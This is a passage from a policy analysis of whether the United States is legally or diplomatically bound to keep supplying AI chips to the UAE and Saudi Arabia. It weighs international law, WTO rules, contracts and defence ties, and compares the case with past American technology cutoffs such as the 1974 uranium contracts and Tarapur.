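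The plea of necessity looks more suitable. It can excuse a government for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Hungary tried that plea too and lost, because the dangers it feared were too uncertain and it had other ways to deal with them. The plea would probably fail for the same reasons if it were used to defend a precautionary slowdown, adopted before anyone could show that harm was close. If the AI texts are non-binding, Washington has no obligation under them and needs neither excuse.

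### Could the Gulf governments bring a claim?

A country is responsible under international law only when it breaches an international obligation. If the framework created none, the UAE would have to base any claim on an obligation from another source.

A Gulf state could argue that American officials bound their country by what they said in public. In 1974, the ICJ held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But France had announced a definite course of action. The Commerce Department's statement that it would "continue to support" chip exports does not specify how many chips or for how long.

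The UAE could instead point to what it had given up. Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba has said that his country chose American technology and is "not hedging". Under the international law doctrine of estoppel, a government can be stopped from going back on a clear statement that another country has relied on to its detriment, but the published US statements are probably too vague for that. The ICJ also ruled in 2018, in a case between Bolivia and Chile, that general international law does not protect a country's "legitimate expectations" by themselves. The UAE therefore has almost no legal way to pursue its strongest grievance, which is disappointed expectations.

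There is also no obvious court to hear a dispute over the AI agreements. Neither public text gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. The court could therefore hear a claim only if Washington consented or another treaty gave it jurisdiction.

### World Trade Organization rules

The United States, the UAE and Saudi Arabia all belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), so Washington does have a binding obligation to both Gulf states on exports. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids members to prohibit or restrict exports to one another, including through licences. A halt to chip exports would appear to breach it. Washington could reply that many of the chips are shipped from Taiwan and so are not American exports, but Article XI also covers a "sale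 for export", which might include Nvidia's sales.

The United States would almost certainly rely on Article XXI, which lets members take action they consider necessary to protect their "essential security interests" in certain situations. One is the supply of goods for a military establishment, which could cover chips for the Emirati armed forces but would be hard to apply to a data center serving ChatGPT. Another is a war or "other emergency in international relations". Washington maintains that each country judges for itself when the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed, and in 2022 other panels rejected the security defense of President Trump's steel and aluminum tariffs.

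The United States would struggle to justify slowing chip exports for safety reasons under GATT Article XXI, because dangerous AI systems are not in themselves an emergency in international relations. It might do better with Article XX, which allows measures necessary to protect human life or health if they don't discriminate unjustifiably. That defence would be far more convincing if American data centers faced the same limits. If the United States blocked chip exports to Abu Dhabi while data-center construction continued in Texas, a WTO panel could reasonably suspect that safety was not the reason.

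Winning a WTO case would gain the UAE little. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing, as the United States did after the steel decisions. Even a final ruling would only permit the UAE to restrict trade in return, for example by raising tariffs on American goods. The UAE still wouldn't get the chips or compensation for empty data centers. China began a WTO complaint about US chip controls in December 2022, and the controls stayed in place.

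### Could companies bring a claim?

Investment treaties often let a foreign company take a government to arbitration. The United States has an investment treaty with Bahrain and a free trade agreement with Oman that protects investors, but nothing comparable in force with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Such a treaty would not help much with chips, because it would protect Emirati investments in the United States, such as MGX's share of the data-center company Aligned, while any loss G42 suffered over chips would be in Abu Dhabi.

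If a slowdown restricted American data centers, their Emirati owners could make the same claims as American owners. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but courts rarely treat a rule as a taking if it only makes property less valuable.

G42 would also struggle to challenge an export decision in an American court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the law under which companies usually sue federal agencies. A constitutional claim might be possible, but it would be hard to win, because a permission the government can withdraw at any time is a poor basis for a property claim.

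That leaves the companies' contracts with each other. Suppliers of controlled goods commonly make delivery conditional on export permission, and many contracts include a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events outside its control, such as government orders, prevent performance. Even without such a clause, the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, excuses a seller if complying in good faith with a government regulation or order makes delivery impracticable. A seller that can still deliver some of the goods must divide them fairly among its customers.

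Nvidia would therefore probably owe G42 or Humain no damages for chips that the government had blocked, though it might have to refund advance payments. The buyers would still have to pay for their buildings, substations and loans. A voluntary slowdown would be riskier for the suppliers. If Washington asked Nvidia to hold back without ordering it to, the company could not easily argue that the law had prevented delivery.

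### Who is bound by the Microsoft–G42 agreement?

The clearest legal duties in the Emirati arrangements come from the 2024 assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42, which Microsoft (2024) described as binding. According to the UAE Embassy, the agreement covers export controls, cybersecurity, data protection and responsible AI.

The contract binds only Microsoft and G42. Under the State Department's criteria, only countries, their agencies and intergovernmental organizations can be parties to an international agreement, so the contract is not one, despite the word "Intergovernmental" in its title. Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration for breaking its promises. The US government never signed the contract, so G42 could not use it against Washington if Washington stopped the chips.

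The contract also covers only part of what G42 wants to build. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* reported that G42 hoped for 10 to 100 times the data-center capacity in its Microsoft agreement. The contract probably doesn't cover Stargate UAE, since Microsoft is not a partner in that project.

Where the contract does apply, it would make a slowdown easier to enforce, because both companies agreed to comply with US laws on trade, security and responsible AI. If Congress or BIS limited advanced AI through such a law, G42's agreement with Microsoft could already require it to comply.

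## Has chip supply become part of the alliance?

The United States probably has no legal duty to supply the Gulf with chips, so the damage from stopping supply would depend largely on how Gulf governments understood the decision. They might treat it as a trade dispute that need not disrupt military cooperation, or they might conclude that the United States had let down an ally and begin to doubt its promises of protection too. No published document makes chips part of a defence commitment. But since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, American officials have increasingly presented the UAE's access to technology as something it earned as a security partner.

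### What the defence ties require

The strongest defence tie between countries is a mutual-defence clause, such as NATO's Article 5, in which each country promises to treat an attack on another as an attack on itself. The United States has published no such promise to the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

US military cooperation with the UAE rests partly on a Defense Cooperation Agreement that took effect in May 2019 and lasts 15 years. The agreement is "not a mutual defense treaty", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026). The US government traditionally keeps the text of such agreements classified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Arab Gulf States, the Iran Conflict, and U.S. Relations* (2026).

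In September 2024 President Biden recognized the UAE as a Major Defense Partner, a status it shared only with India. The status provides for joint training, exercises and other military cooperation. In the same White House statement, Biden affirmed an American commitment to the UAE's "security and territorial defense" and to helping it obtain the weapons it needed. He did not promise that American forces would fight for the UAE, though the wording sounds close to a guarantee. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reaffirmed the commitment to Emirati security in similarly general terms when he visited in June 2026, four months into the war.

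The American and Emirati defence ministers signed a letter of intent in May 2025, the same week as the AI framework. They agreed to work out a plan for closer cooperation and paired the UAE with the Texas National Guard. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Trump administration had designated the UAE a Major Defense Partner that week, though Biden had done so eight months earlier. The newspaper also compared the UAE with India, which had gained licence-free access to many American military and dual-use goods after becoming a defence partner. India's case set a precedent for easing export controls on a country because of its defence status, and the UAE followed it in July 2026.

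The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Defense Agreement in November 2025, during the visit that produced their AI memorandum. They did not release the text, according to the Middle East Institute. In its summary, the White House wrote that the agreement would make it easier for American defence companies to operate in the kingdom and would bring in Saudi money to help cover US costs, and that the kingdom affirmed the United States as its primary strategic partner. The White House did not mention a duty to defend Saudi Arabia in the summary.

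The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organization, reported that Trump had indicated to journalists that the accord committed the United States to defending Saudi Arabia, but had given no details. The Saudi crown prince wanted terms like those Qatar received after Israel struck Doha in September 2025, when Trump issued an executive order to defend Qatar from foreign attack. Hartung (2025), in *Congress Should Push Back Against the New US-Saudi Arms Agreement*, warned against letting lucrative business deals tie the United States to a government that could draw it into another war. The unpublished text could contain a promise of defence, but if it does, the White House left the most important provision out of a summary meant to advertise the agreement.

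Trump also announced during the visit that Saudi Arabia would become a major non-NATO ally. The status brings military and economic privileges but no security commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *US designates Saudi major non-NATO ally as MBS visits Washington*. The White House's *Presidential Determination on Designation of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026) formally grants the status only for the purposes of two laws, one on foreign assistance and one on arms exports. A president can end the status after giving Congress 30 days' notice, under the U.S. Code's *Designation of major non-NATO allies*. The Saudi delegation understood these limits, according to Al Majalla's *No US-Saudi defence treaty yet, but a good first step*.

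| Tie | Date | What it provides | Duty of mutual defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE Defense Cooperation Agreement | In force May 2019, for 15 years | Military cooperation | No |
| UAE Major Defense Partner status | September 2024 | Joint training, exercises and collaboration | No |
| UAE letter of intent | May 2025 | A plan for closer cooperation | No |
| Saudi Strategic Defense Agreement | November 2025 | Access for US defence firms, Saudi payments towards US costs | None in the official summary; text unpublished |
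| Saudi major non-NATO ally status | Announced November 2025, formal January 2026 | Privileges under two US laws | No |

In August 2026, Saudi Arabia obtained a mutual-defence clause from Turkey and Pakistan rather than the United States. The pact treats an attack on one of its three members as an attack on all. The Washington Examiner's *Stop calling it Sunni NATO* interprets it as insurance against relying too much on any single power. That interpretation is consistent with Chatham House's *Saudi Arabia still views the US as its main strategic partner* (2026), published two days before the signing.

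These titles are a poor guide to who gets chips. Saudi Arabia is an "ally" under American law, but Humain still needs an export licence for every chip it imports. The UAE does not have that title, yet G42 can import chips without a licence. Any evidence that chips have become part of the security relationship has to come from what officials said and did about chips.

### How officials linked chips to security

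In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an international initiative to secure the supply chains that AI depends on, from minerals to computing power. The department called computing power one of several "shared strategic assets" around which countries were organizing, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The UAE signed the initiative's declaration on January 14, 2026. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, lists Qatar and the UAE as the eighth and ninth signatories and describes economic and national security as "now inextricable".

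The declaration is cautious. Its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, as quoted in The Korea Times (2025). They promise only to try, and the declaration leaves open who counts as trusted. Washington could therefore stop a shipment and still claim to be keeping its commitment.

Pax Silica's membership also makes it hard to describe as a defence pact. The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU in June 2026, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives supply chains, prosperity and economic security as the reasons. That month, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the initiative's second summit that critical technologies must remain in the hands of trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). His remark justifies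 keeping chips from outsiders but doesn't entitle members to any particular supply. The UAE put more weight on its relationship with the United States. Its representative spoke of reinforcing trust built over more than 50 years of partnership, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*.

The working group under the May 2025 framework was a more direct channel. The governments had promised to set it up within 30 days, but it first met on March 26, 2026, more than ten months after the announcement. By then the war was almost four weeks old. Three days before the meeting, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told an audience that "in light of current events" the group's work was "even more meaningful" (The National, 2026). Helberg, an economic official, did not explain the connection, but he was treating a regional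 war as a reason to take AI cooperation more seriously.

In an April 6 statement on the meeting, the State Department said the United States stood by the deal and by "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips", provided the UAE could show that it was complying with security requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The statement was considerably more explicit than the framework's published text, but it gave no quantity or period. The UAE could meet the condition through its own conduct, and the department acknowledged G42's progress on the "already operational" system of security controls for American technology. If Washington later cut off a company that was following the rules, Emirati officials could cite the statement's wording on continued access.

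According to secondhand accounts, the statement also called American commitments "ironclad", a word US officials often use when they promise to defend treaty allies. The word does not appear in the passages that Bloomberg Government quoted, so it is unclear which commitments it described. If it described the defence of the UAE, the department put a security guarantee and chip access in the same document, which would be the best official evidence that the two are linked. If it described the AI partnership, it added emphasis to a promise that still depended on security compliance. The second reading is more likely because the quoted passages are about export controls, investment screening and G42's safeguards. Under either reading, the word would not create a duty to defend the UAE.

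### What the war did to the data centers

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran retaliated against all six Gulf monarchies. By May 17 it had fired more than 6,700 drones and missiles at them, some after a ceasefire was declared on April 8. Iran aimed nearly half the attacks at the UAE, according to the Congressional Research Service. Air defences stopped the vast majority, but the rest damaged gas and aluminum plants and an electrical generator at the Barakah nuclear power plant.

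Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that an Amazon site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline (carried by MSN as *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*, 2026). Amazon had told customers to move their data to other regions and had set no date for finishing repairs.

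The Congressional Research Service seems to be mistaken in treating the damaged Amazon site in Abu Dhabi as part of Stargate UAE. Reuters describes the two as separate projects, and Stargate UAE was still under construction when Amazon's customers lost service.

In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE itself in a video with a map that purported to show the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The Straits Times reported that two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. The location was not publicly known until then. The data center would therefore be exposed both because of its American links and because it is near a base that American forces use.

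By September the UAE was revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus, six people told Reuters. Four said the project, designed for a single 26-square-kilometer site, would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Three sources said the new design included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. The first phase would continue at the original site, with some added protection.

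G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned but that the details were under continuous review. Both statements can be true if G42 meant that work on the first phase was progressing as planned. Reuters could not determine how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how much the changes would add to the cost and schedule.

It is also less certain that OpenAI will be the project's main customer. American and Emirati officials had said it would be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the 5 gigawatts. In September, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that OpenAI had not signed a lease, and the newspaper described the deal as apparently stalled. OpenAI told Reuters that month it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE. It may be waiting for the new design or for the fighting to end, or just negotiating the price.

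These setbacks make it unfair to blame the whole delay on the United States. If Washington slowed chip deliveries while the UAE was still deciding where to build, some of the missing chips would have had nowhere to go. The UAE has not given up the project. Moving a data center into a mountain is expensive, and a government would hardly consider it unless it still expected to receive chips. In May 2026 Ambassador Al Otaiba confirmed that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had been delivered, according to the UAE Embassy.

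The war has also tied the data centers to defence, because a site that needs interceptors depends on whoever supplies them, and no other country can give the UAE as much military help as the United States. Since the war began, the Trump administration has notified Congress of about $8.6 billion in possible arms sales to the UAE, including a $2.1 billion system for defending fixed sites against small drones. But the UAE also works with other countries on defence. It has let Israeli soldiers operate an Iron Dome battery on its territory and signed a ten-year military-technical agreement with Ukraine, and it is developing an air defence system with a South Korean company. Al Otaiba's assurance that his country is not hedging was about technology, where the UAE has been more exclusive than in defence.

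### Why Washington gave the UAE better terms

In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the war with Iran as a reason for raising the UAE's export status. BIS announced that it was acting "in recognition of" the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, "including Operation Epic Fury", the US campaign against Iran. In the Federal Register rule, BIS credited the UAE with a "key role" in that operation and with decades of work against Iran and the armed groups it backs. It did not say what the UAE had done during the war. The UAE hosts American forces, and press reports say it carried out its own airstrikes on Iranian energy sites.

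The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented the chips as the reward. BIS's press release supports a narrower reading, in which the UAE earned easier access to military equipment by helping in the war and easier access to chips by keeping its side of a commercial bargain. The release gives defence reasons for changing the UAE's country group, which made it easier to export military goods and ended restrictions on support for the UAE's drone programs. It discusses chips in a separate paragraph, giving as reasons the May 2025 AI framework and the UAE's renewed promise of matching investment.

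The rule makes the distinction harder to maintain. BIS presented all of the rule's changes, including the chip exemption, as consistent with the "close U.S.-UAE military and commercial partnership". Emirati officials received both benefits in the same document, so they had little reason to separate them. On its web page about the AI partnership, the UAE Embassy quotes BIS on the UAE's defence status and its support for American security interests, and calls advanced technology the "newest pillar" of a relationship founded partly on security cooperation. Freifeld's Reuters report also described the rule as a boost to relations between "the two allies".

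Saudi Arabia's case suggests that helping in the war was not enough to earn licence-free chips. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both reportedly carried out strikes on Iran, yet BIS did not give Saudi Arabia the exemption it gave the UAE. The comparison is imperfect because Saudi Arabia also called for de-escalation and promoted peace talks, while the UAE took a more forceful line. But the UAE also had a more specific AI agreement and a matching-investment promise, which probably influenced the decision.

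BIS also thanked the UAE for past help without promising anything in return for future help. The rule doesn't make chip supply depend on access to bases or support in another war, nor does it guarantee supply for as long as the military partnership lasts. If G42 has not become an American company by April 6, 2027, it will have to apply to keep its approval.

### How the Gulf would understand a withdrawal

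There is a good case that withdrawing chip supply would remain a trade dispute. The four-sentence framework contains no defence condition, and the White House's November 2025 fact sheet listed the Saudi AI memorandum with nuclear energy and minerals, separately from the defence agreement. Washington has also delayed chips before without losing military cooperation. In 2025 it held up the UAE's chips for about five months over investment, and within a year the UAE was giving the wartime help that BIS later praised.

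That delay is a weaker precedent now than it was before the war. Since 2025 the UAE has come under fire as a host of American forces and data centers. In August 2026 it also suspended trade and financial transactions with Iran, reportedly at Washington's request, although it had supplied about a third of Iran's imports in 2024. Emirati leaders could reasonably feel that they have taken serious risks for the United States. If they lost their chips for reasons unrelated to their conduct, they would probably weigh the loss against those risks rather than against the wording of a press release.

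The UAE might also see a halt in chip shipments as part of a pattern. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June that the war might be raising "pivotal questions" in the Gulf about American security commitments. If the UAE already doubted that Washington would protect it, it could take a broken promise on technology as further evidence. But if radars and interceptors kept arriving, it might conclude the opposite, because the United States would be visibly keeping the commitment that mattered most to Emirati survival. Whether the UAE felt abandoned would probably depend more on those deliveries than on how Washington explained the chip decision.

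The UAE would therefore probably regard a withdrawal as more serious than an ordinary trade dispute, even though the United States would not have broken a defence obligation. American officials are partly responsible, because they also mentioned the war when they could have justified the July rule entirely by the UAE's investment and export controls.

In Saudi Arabia the link between chips and defence is weaker. The kingdom received its AI memorandum, chip approvals, defence agreement and ally status within a few days, and the House Republican Policy Committee describes them together in its summary of the partnership. But the published statements on Saudi chips do not present them as given in return for military help. A Saudi complaint would more likely be about the AI partnership itself, which expressly covers chip supply.

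In May 2026 Trump wrote that it should be "mandatory" for Saudi Arabia and several other countries to join the Abraham Accords, the agreements under which Arab states recognize Israel. According to Chatham House, Riyadh's position is that a close partnership with Washington should not depend on joining. If the United States cut off chips while that disagreement continued and cited AI safety, Saudi leaders could suspect that the real purpose was to pressure them over Israel.

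## What has it cost the United States to withdraw promised technology?

If the United States stopped supplying chips, the Gulf governments would have little chance of suing it, but they could buy from someone else, invest less in America or demand firmer guarantees in the next negotiation. Other governments might also trust American promises less, though political scientists disagree about how often that happens. These effects can be checked against past cases, because since 1974 Washington has several times withheld technology that it had offered to a partner. In one case it did so under a safety law that Congress passed after the promise.

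### Credibility and reputation

Lipson argued in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991) that a treaty makes a promise more believable because a government that signs one stakes its country's reputation on keeping it. Lipson compared historical agreements and did not run a statistical test. On this account, governments choose informal agreements to avoid a visible pledge or a fight over ratification, to settle something quickly and quietly, or to stay free to change or renounce the deal. Informal agreements can still cover grave matters, such as the end of the Cuban missile crisis.

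By this reasoning, the United States staked less on the UAE framework than it would have on a treaty, and the UAE presumably knew that when it accepted four sentences in a press release. But part of Lipson's explanation is that informal promises are less visible, and this one was very visible because Trump attended the unveiling of the campus in Abu Dhabi. Washington could easily back out under the framework's wording, but it would be awkward to deny having promised anything after such a public event.

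*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) uses a game-theory model to compare two ways leaders can make a commitment believable. They can tie their hands by committing so publicly that people at home will punish them for going back on it, a punishment Fearon calls audience costs. Or they can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a troop deployment. In the model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

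Washington did little to tie its hands or sink costs in the Gulf. Few American voters would punish a president for keeping chips from Abu Dhabi, and some members of Congress would welcome it. Approving a sale also costs the US government almost nothing, because the buyer pays Nvidia. The Gulf side did sink costs, since G42 sold its Chinese holdings and began building a very large data center. Fearon's model is about leaders who may have to fight, so its results may not apply to trade. But his distinction between tying hands and sinking costs helps explain why the UAE would lose much more than the United States if the deal failed.

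Most research on whether other countries draw lessons from such episodes is about resolve, a government's willingness to stand firm or fight. Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of crises among the European powers before the First World War, argues that leaders attribute behavior they dislike to the other side's character and behavior they like to its circumstances. A government that lets down an ally may therefore look unreliable to that ally but not to a country with no stake in the matter.

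Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) examines how decision-makers assessed their opponents during the crises of the 1930s and the Cold War. Press found no evidence that Nazi leaders used Britain and France's earlier retreats to predict what the two countries would do, or that American officials judged the Soviet Union that way. Both groups looked at the opponent's military power and what it had at stake.

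In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo replied that this evidence misses much of the effect. Observers often infer a country's interests from its past actions, so interests and reputation are not separate explanations. Studying crises also leaves out challenges that never happened because the challenger expected resistance. In their own statistical analysis of disputes between states, countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges, even when the circumstances differed from those of the first dispute.

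In War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, the two researchers also mentioned findings closer to the Gulf case. The findings show that countries that keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms than those that break them. A critic replied there that a country's record probably does influence others, but that the United States does not have to intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. A later review article, *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, described a step toward consensus that reputation matters, and more in some conditions than in others.

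If this is right, a chip cutoff would make the UAE think worse of the United States as a supplier, whatever reason Washington gave. Other buyers of American chips might also think worse of it if they thought they were in a similar position. A country like Japan would be much less likely to start doubting that American forces would defend it.

### The uranium cutoff of 1974

Most nuclear power plants run on enriched uranium, whose share of the isotope uranium-235 has been raised from 0.7 percent to 2 or 3 percent. In the early 1970s the United States was the only country that sold enrichment services abroad on a large scale. Its Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran three enrichment plants and had a policy of assuring each customer of fuel for the expected life of its reactor. According to GAO, Congress's auditing agency, American agreements with foreign governments promised "equitable access"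 to U.S. enrichment capacity. Officials had said this meant first come, first served.

In 1973 the AEC began requiring customers to sign contracts eight years before their first delivery, and it gave those who needed fuel by mid-1982 until June 30, 1974. Customers rushed to sign. By the deadline, contracts and requests covered reactors with a combined capacity of 364,000 megawatts, but the three plants could supply only about 320,000. The AEC had stopped signing contracts earlier that month, except with Egypt, Israel and Iran, to which President Nixon had made personal commitments.

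In August 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission gave firm contracts to all 15 pending American requests but to only 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 received conditional contracts, which would take effect only if regulators approved the use of recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. The commission then stopped taking orders for long-term contracts. Three days before he resigned, Nixon assured the 45 that the United States would supply them in any event. The following year a White House official still called the episode a "debacle" (Elliott, in *Memorandum From David Elliott of the National Security Council Staff*).

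European governments built their own supply. France led Eurodif, whose other shareholders were Spain, Italy, Belgium and Iran. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands owned Urenco. Both companies were producing enriched uranium by the end of the decade. According to *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* (Montange, 1986), the closing of the order book forced foreign governments to develop these plants.

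That overstates the effect, because the Europeans had started before the cutoff. In March 1974 the AEC's Brussels office reported little European interest in new American contracts, partly because plans for Eurodif and Urenco were firming up. By mid-July the European Communities had passed a resolution on building enrichment capacity, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard 1974). The oil crisis gave them another reason to want their own supply. GAO's more cautious judgment, that the AEC's announcement "may have further encouraged" foreign suppliers, fits the dates better.

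American officials worried more about losing influence than about losing sales. A Ford administration memo, now in the Ford Library, warned that the US position was "seriously eroding". Long-term fuel contracts had let Washington insist on safeguards against the use of nuclear material in weapons, but a customer with another supplier could refuse them. The AEC had also wanted private American companies to build the next plants, but they did not. A group led by the construction company Bechtel had been negotiating with customers over a plant that would cost nearly $3 billion, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*.

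The United States had once monopolized the uranium enrichment market, but by 1983 the market was highly competitive, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Uranium Enrichment* (1983). Montange reports that in 1985 the non-communist world could enrich almost twice as much uranium as it needed, and that about three-quarters of the excess capacity was American. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the government's enrichment plants, planned to write off $4 billion of its $7.5 billion investment.

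The broken promise explains only part of that loss. American officials had overestimated the demand for enriched uranium about tenfold, and they would have had too much capacity even if no European plant had existed. But without Eurodif and Urenco, foreign customers would have had far fewer alternatives when American prices rose. The United States never recovered its old position. A later Congressional Research Service report, *The Front End of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, counted one commercial enrichment plant operating in the country, owned by Urenco, which could meet about a third of the needs of American reactors.

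### Tarapur: a fuel promise and a safety law

India held a much firmer promise than the UAE does. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised that it "will sell" India all the enriched uranium needed for a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, up to 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, published the agreement in *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971). General Electric supplied the two reactors, and India agreed to run them only on American fuel, which made it dependent on the United States for that fuel for the agreement's 30-year term, until 1993.

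In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, not from Tarapur. The explosion was nonetheless a main reason Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in March 1978. After a grace period, the act barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed fuel exports, from approving sales to any country without nuclear weapons unless it accepted "full-scope" safeguards, meaning international inspection of all its peaceful nuclear facilities. India allowed inspections at Tarapur but not at plants it had built itself. It said it would open those when every other country, including the nuclear powers, did the same.

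In the State Department's view, India had not broken the fuel agreement. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher told two committees of the U.S. Senate (1980) that the fuel was under safeguards, that India had not reprocessed it to extract plutonium, and that India had met its other obligations. Congress had added a condition not in the original agreement. If G42 were following every rule, a limit on AI chips adopted for safety would put the UAE in much the same position.

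In May 1980 the commission rejected two fuel shipments totaling 38 tons. President Carter overruled it the next month, as the act allowed, and Congress then had 60 days to reverse his decision. At the hearings, each side argued that its choice would do more to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

Christopher argued that keeping the promise would preserve American control. India had said it would consider itself bound by the agreement only while Washington supplied the fuel. If the shipments stopped, India might reprocess the American fuel already at Tarapur, withdraw from the safeguards there, and turn to the Soviet Union for more fuel. A refusal would also "cast a long shadow" over relations with India, just after the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan.

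The day before Christopher testified, Senator Abraham Ribicoff warned that an exception for India would lead other countries to ask for their own. He pointed out that earlier American concessions, including a shipment in March 1979, had brought no progress in talks on safeguards. Henry Rowen of Stanford University called India's position close to blackmail. He said that more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium in Tarapur's used fuel served as "a kind of hostage", and that India would be free to do what it liked with the plutonium in 1993 anyway.

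The administration tried to limit the damage to the new law by arguing that both applications fell within the grace period, so approving them would set no precedent. The commission disagreed. On September 18 the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the fuel. Six days later the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow the shipments, after President Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Blocking the shipments required a majority in both chambers, so the two-vote margin in the Senate was enough for Carter to keep the promise.

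### What India did, and what the dispute cost

After Carter's victory, the United States sent the first shipment he had promised, but the second never arrived. Foreign Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao set out India's complaint in April 1981, as recorded in the Parliament of India's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). He said a 1978 law could not apply retroactively to a 1963 agreement, and that some of the delays were so long that they "almost amount to default". When India asked for an assurance of uninterrupted fuel, American officials replied formally that the agreement made assurances unnecessary, but told India informally that further supplies would be difficult.

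The American side then suggested ending the agreement amicably. A dispatch in NZPA's *U.S. 'has cut Indian N-link'* reported that Washington had decided to end it unilaterally, but Rao denied this. India did not end it either, and Rao later explained that parts of it benefited India. An Indian editorial, *Breach of an agreement* (Girilal Jain Archive), had already accepted that the United States had not formally broken the agreement but argued that it had done so in essence.

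The Wisconsin Project, an American research group that works against nuclear proliferation, made a reasonable case in *Tarapur* that India was itself in breach, because it already claimed the right to use Tarapur's plutonium for any purpose, including weapons, once the agreement expired. But Washington's main explanation for stopping the fuel was the 1978 act, not a breach by India.

In July 1982, the two governments settled on a US proposal that France supply the fuel and the rest of the 1963 agreement stay in force. Rao told India's upper house in October that France had accepted India's position on reprocessing but wanted safeguards to continue after 1993, which India refused (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). French fuel arrived in May 1983.

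The French deal prevented most of what Christopher had feared. India kept the safeguards at Tarapur and did not turn to the Soviet Union for the fuel. The plant kept running, though the delays had made it harder to operate. But the quarrel continued, and in August 1983 a group of senators introduced *Senate Resolution 198* over an urgent Indian request for reactor parts.

Tarapur also affected the next nuclear agreement between the two countries, negotiated in the 2000s. India insisted on protection against another interruption in fuel supply. The United States promised to support an Indian reserve of nuclear fuel and, if supplies failed, to help bring together other supplier countries to restore them. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011), a Congressional Research Service report, lists fuel supply among the issues for Congress. Washington had to offer more to be believed 25 years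 after breaking its promise, and this is probably the clearest lasting harm it suffered from doing so.

The memory also grew less accurate. American fuel kept arriving at Tarapur, sometimes late, until after the Senate vote of 1980. Yet Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, warned Indian readers that the United States had left Tarapur "high and dry" in the mid-1970s. If the UAE came to remember a slowdown as a cutoff, a careful American explanation during the slowdown might not help much later.

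The withdrawal did not make India give up its nuclear program. India never accepted full-scope safeguards, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Supporters of the act could answer that it was meant to set a rule for everyone, and in 1992 the other main nuclear suppliers adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of new sales. If they had done so in 1978, France could not have replaced the United States at Tarapur. That would have been harder on India, but the United States would have looked less like the one supplier that broke its word.

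### The Soviet gas pipeline

In 1982 the United States angered partners to whom it had made no direct promise. West European governments were helping the Soviet Union build a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe, and several European manufacturers had contracts to supply turbines and compressors that used American parts or designs. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that made equipment under American licences, including under existing contracts.

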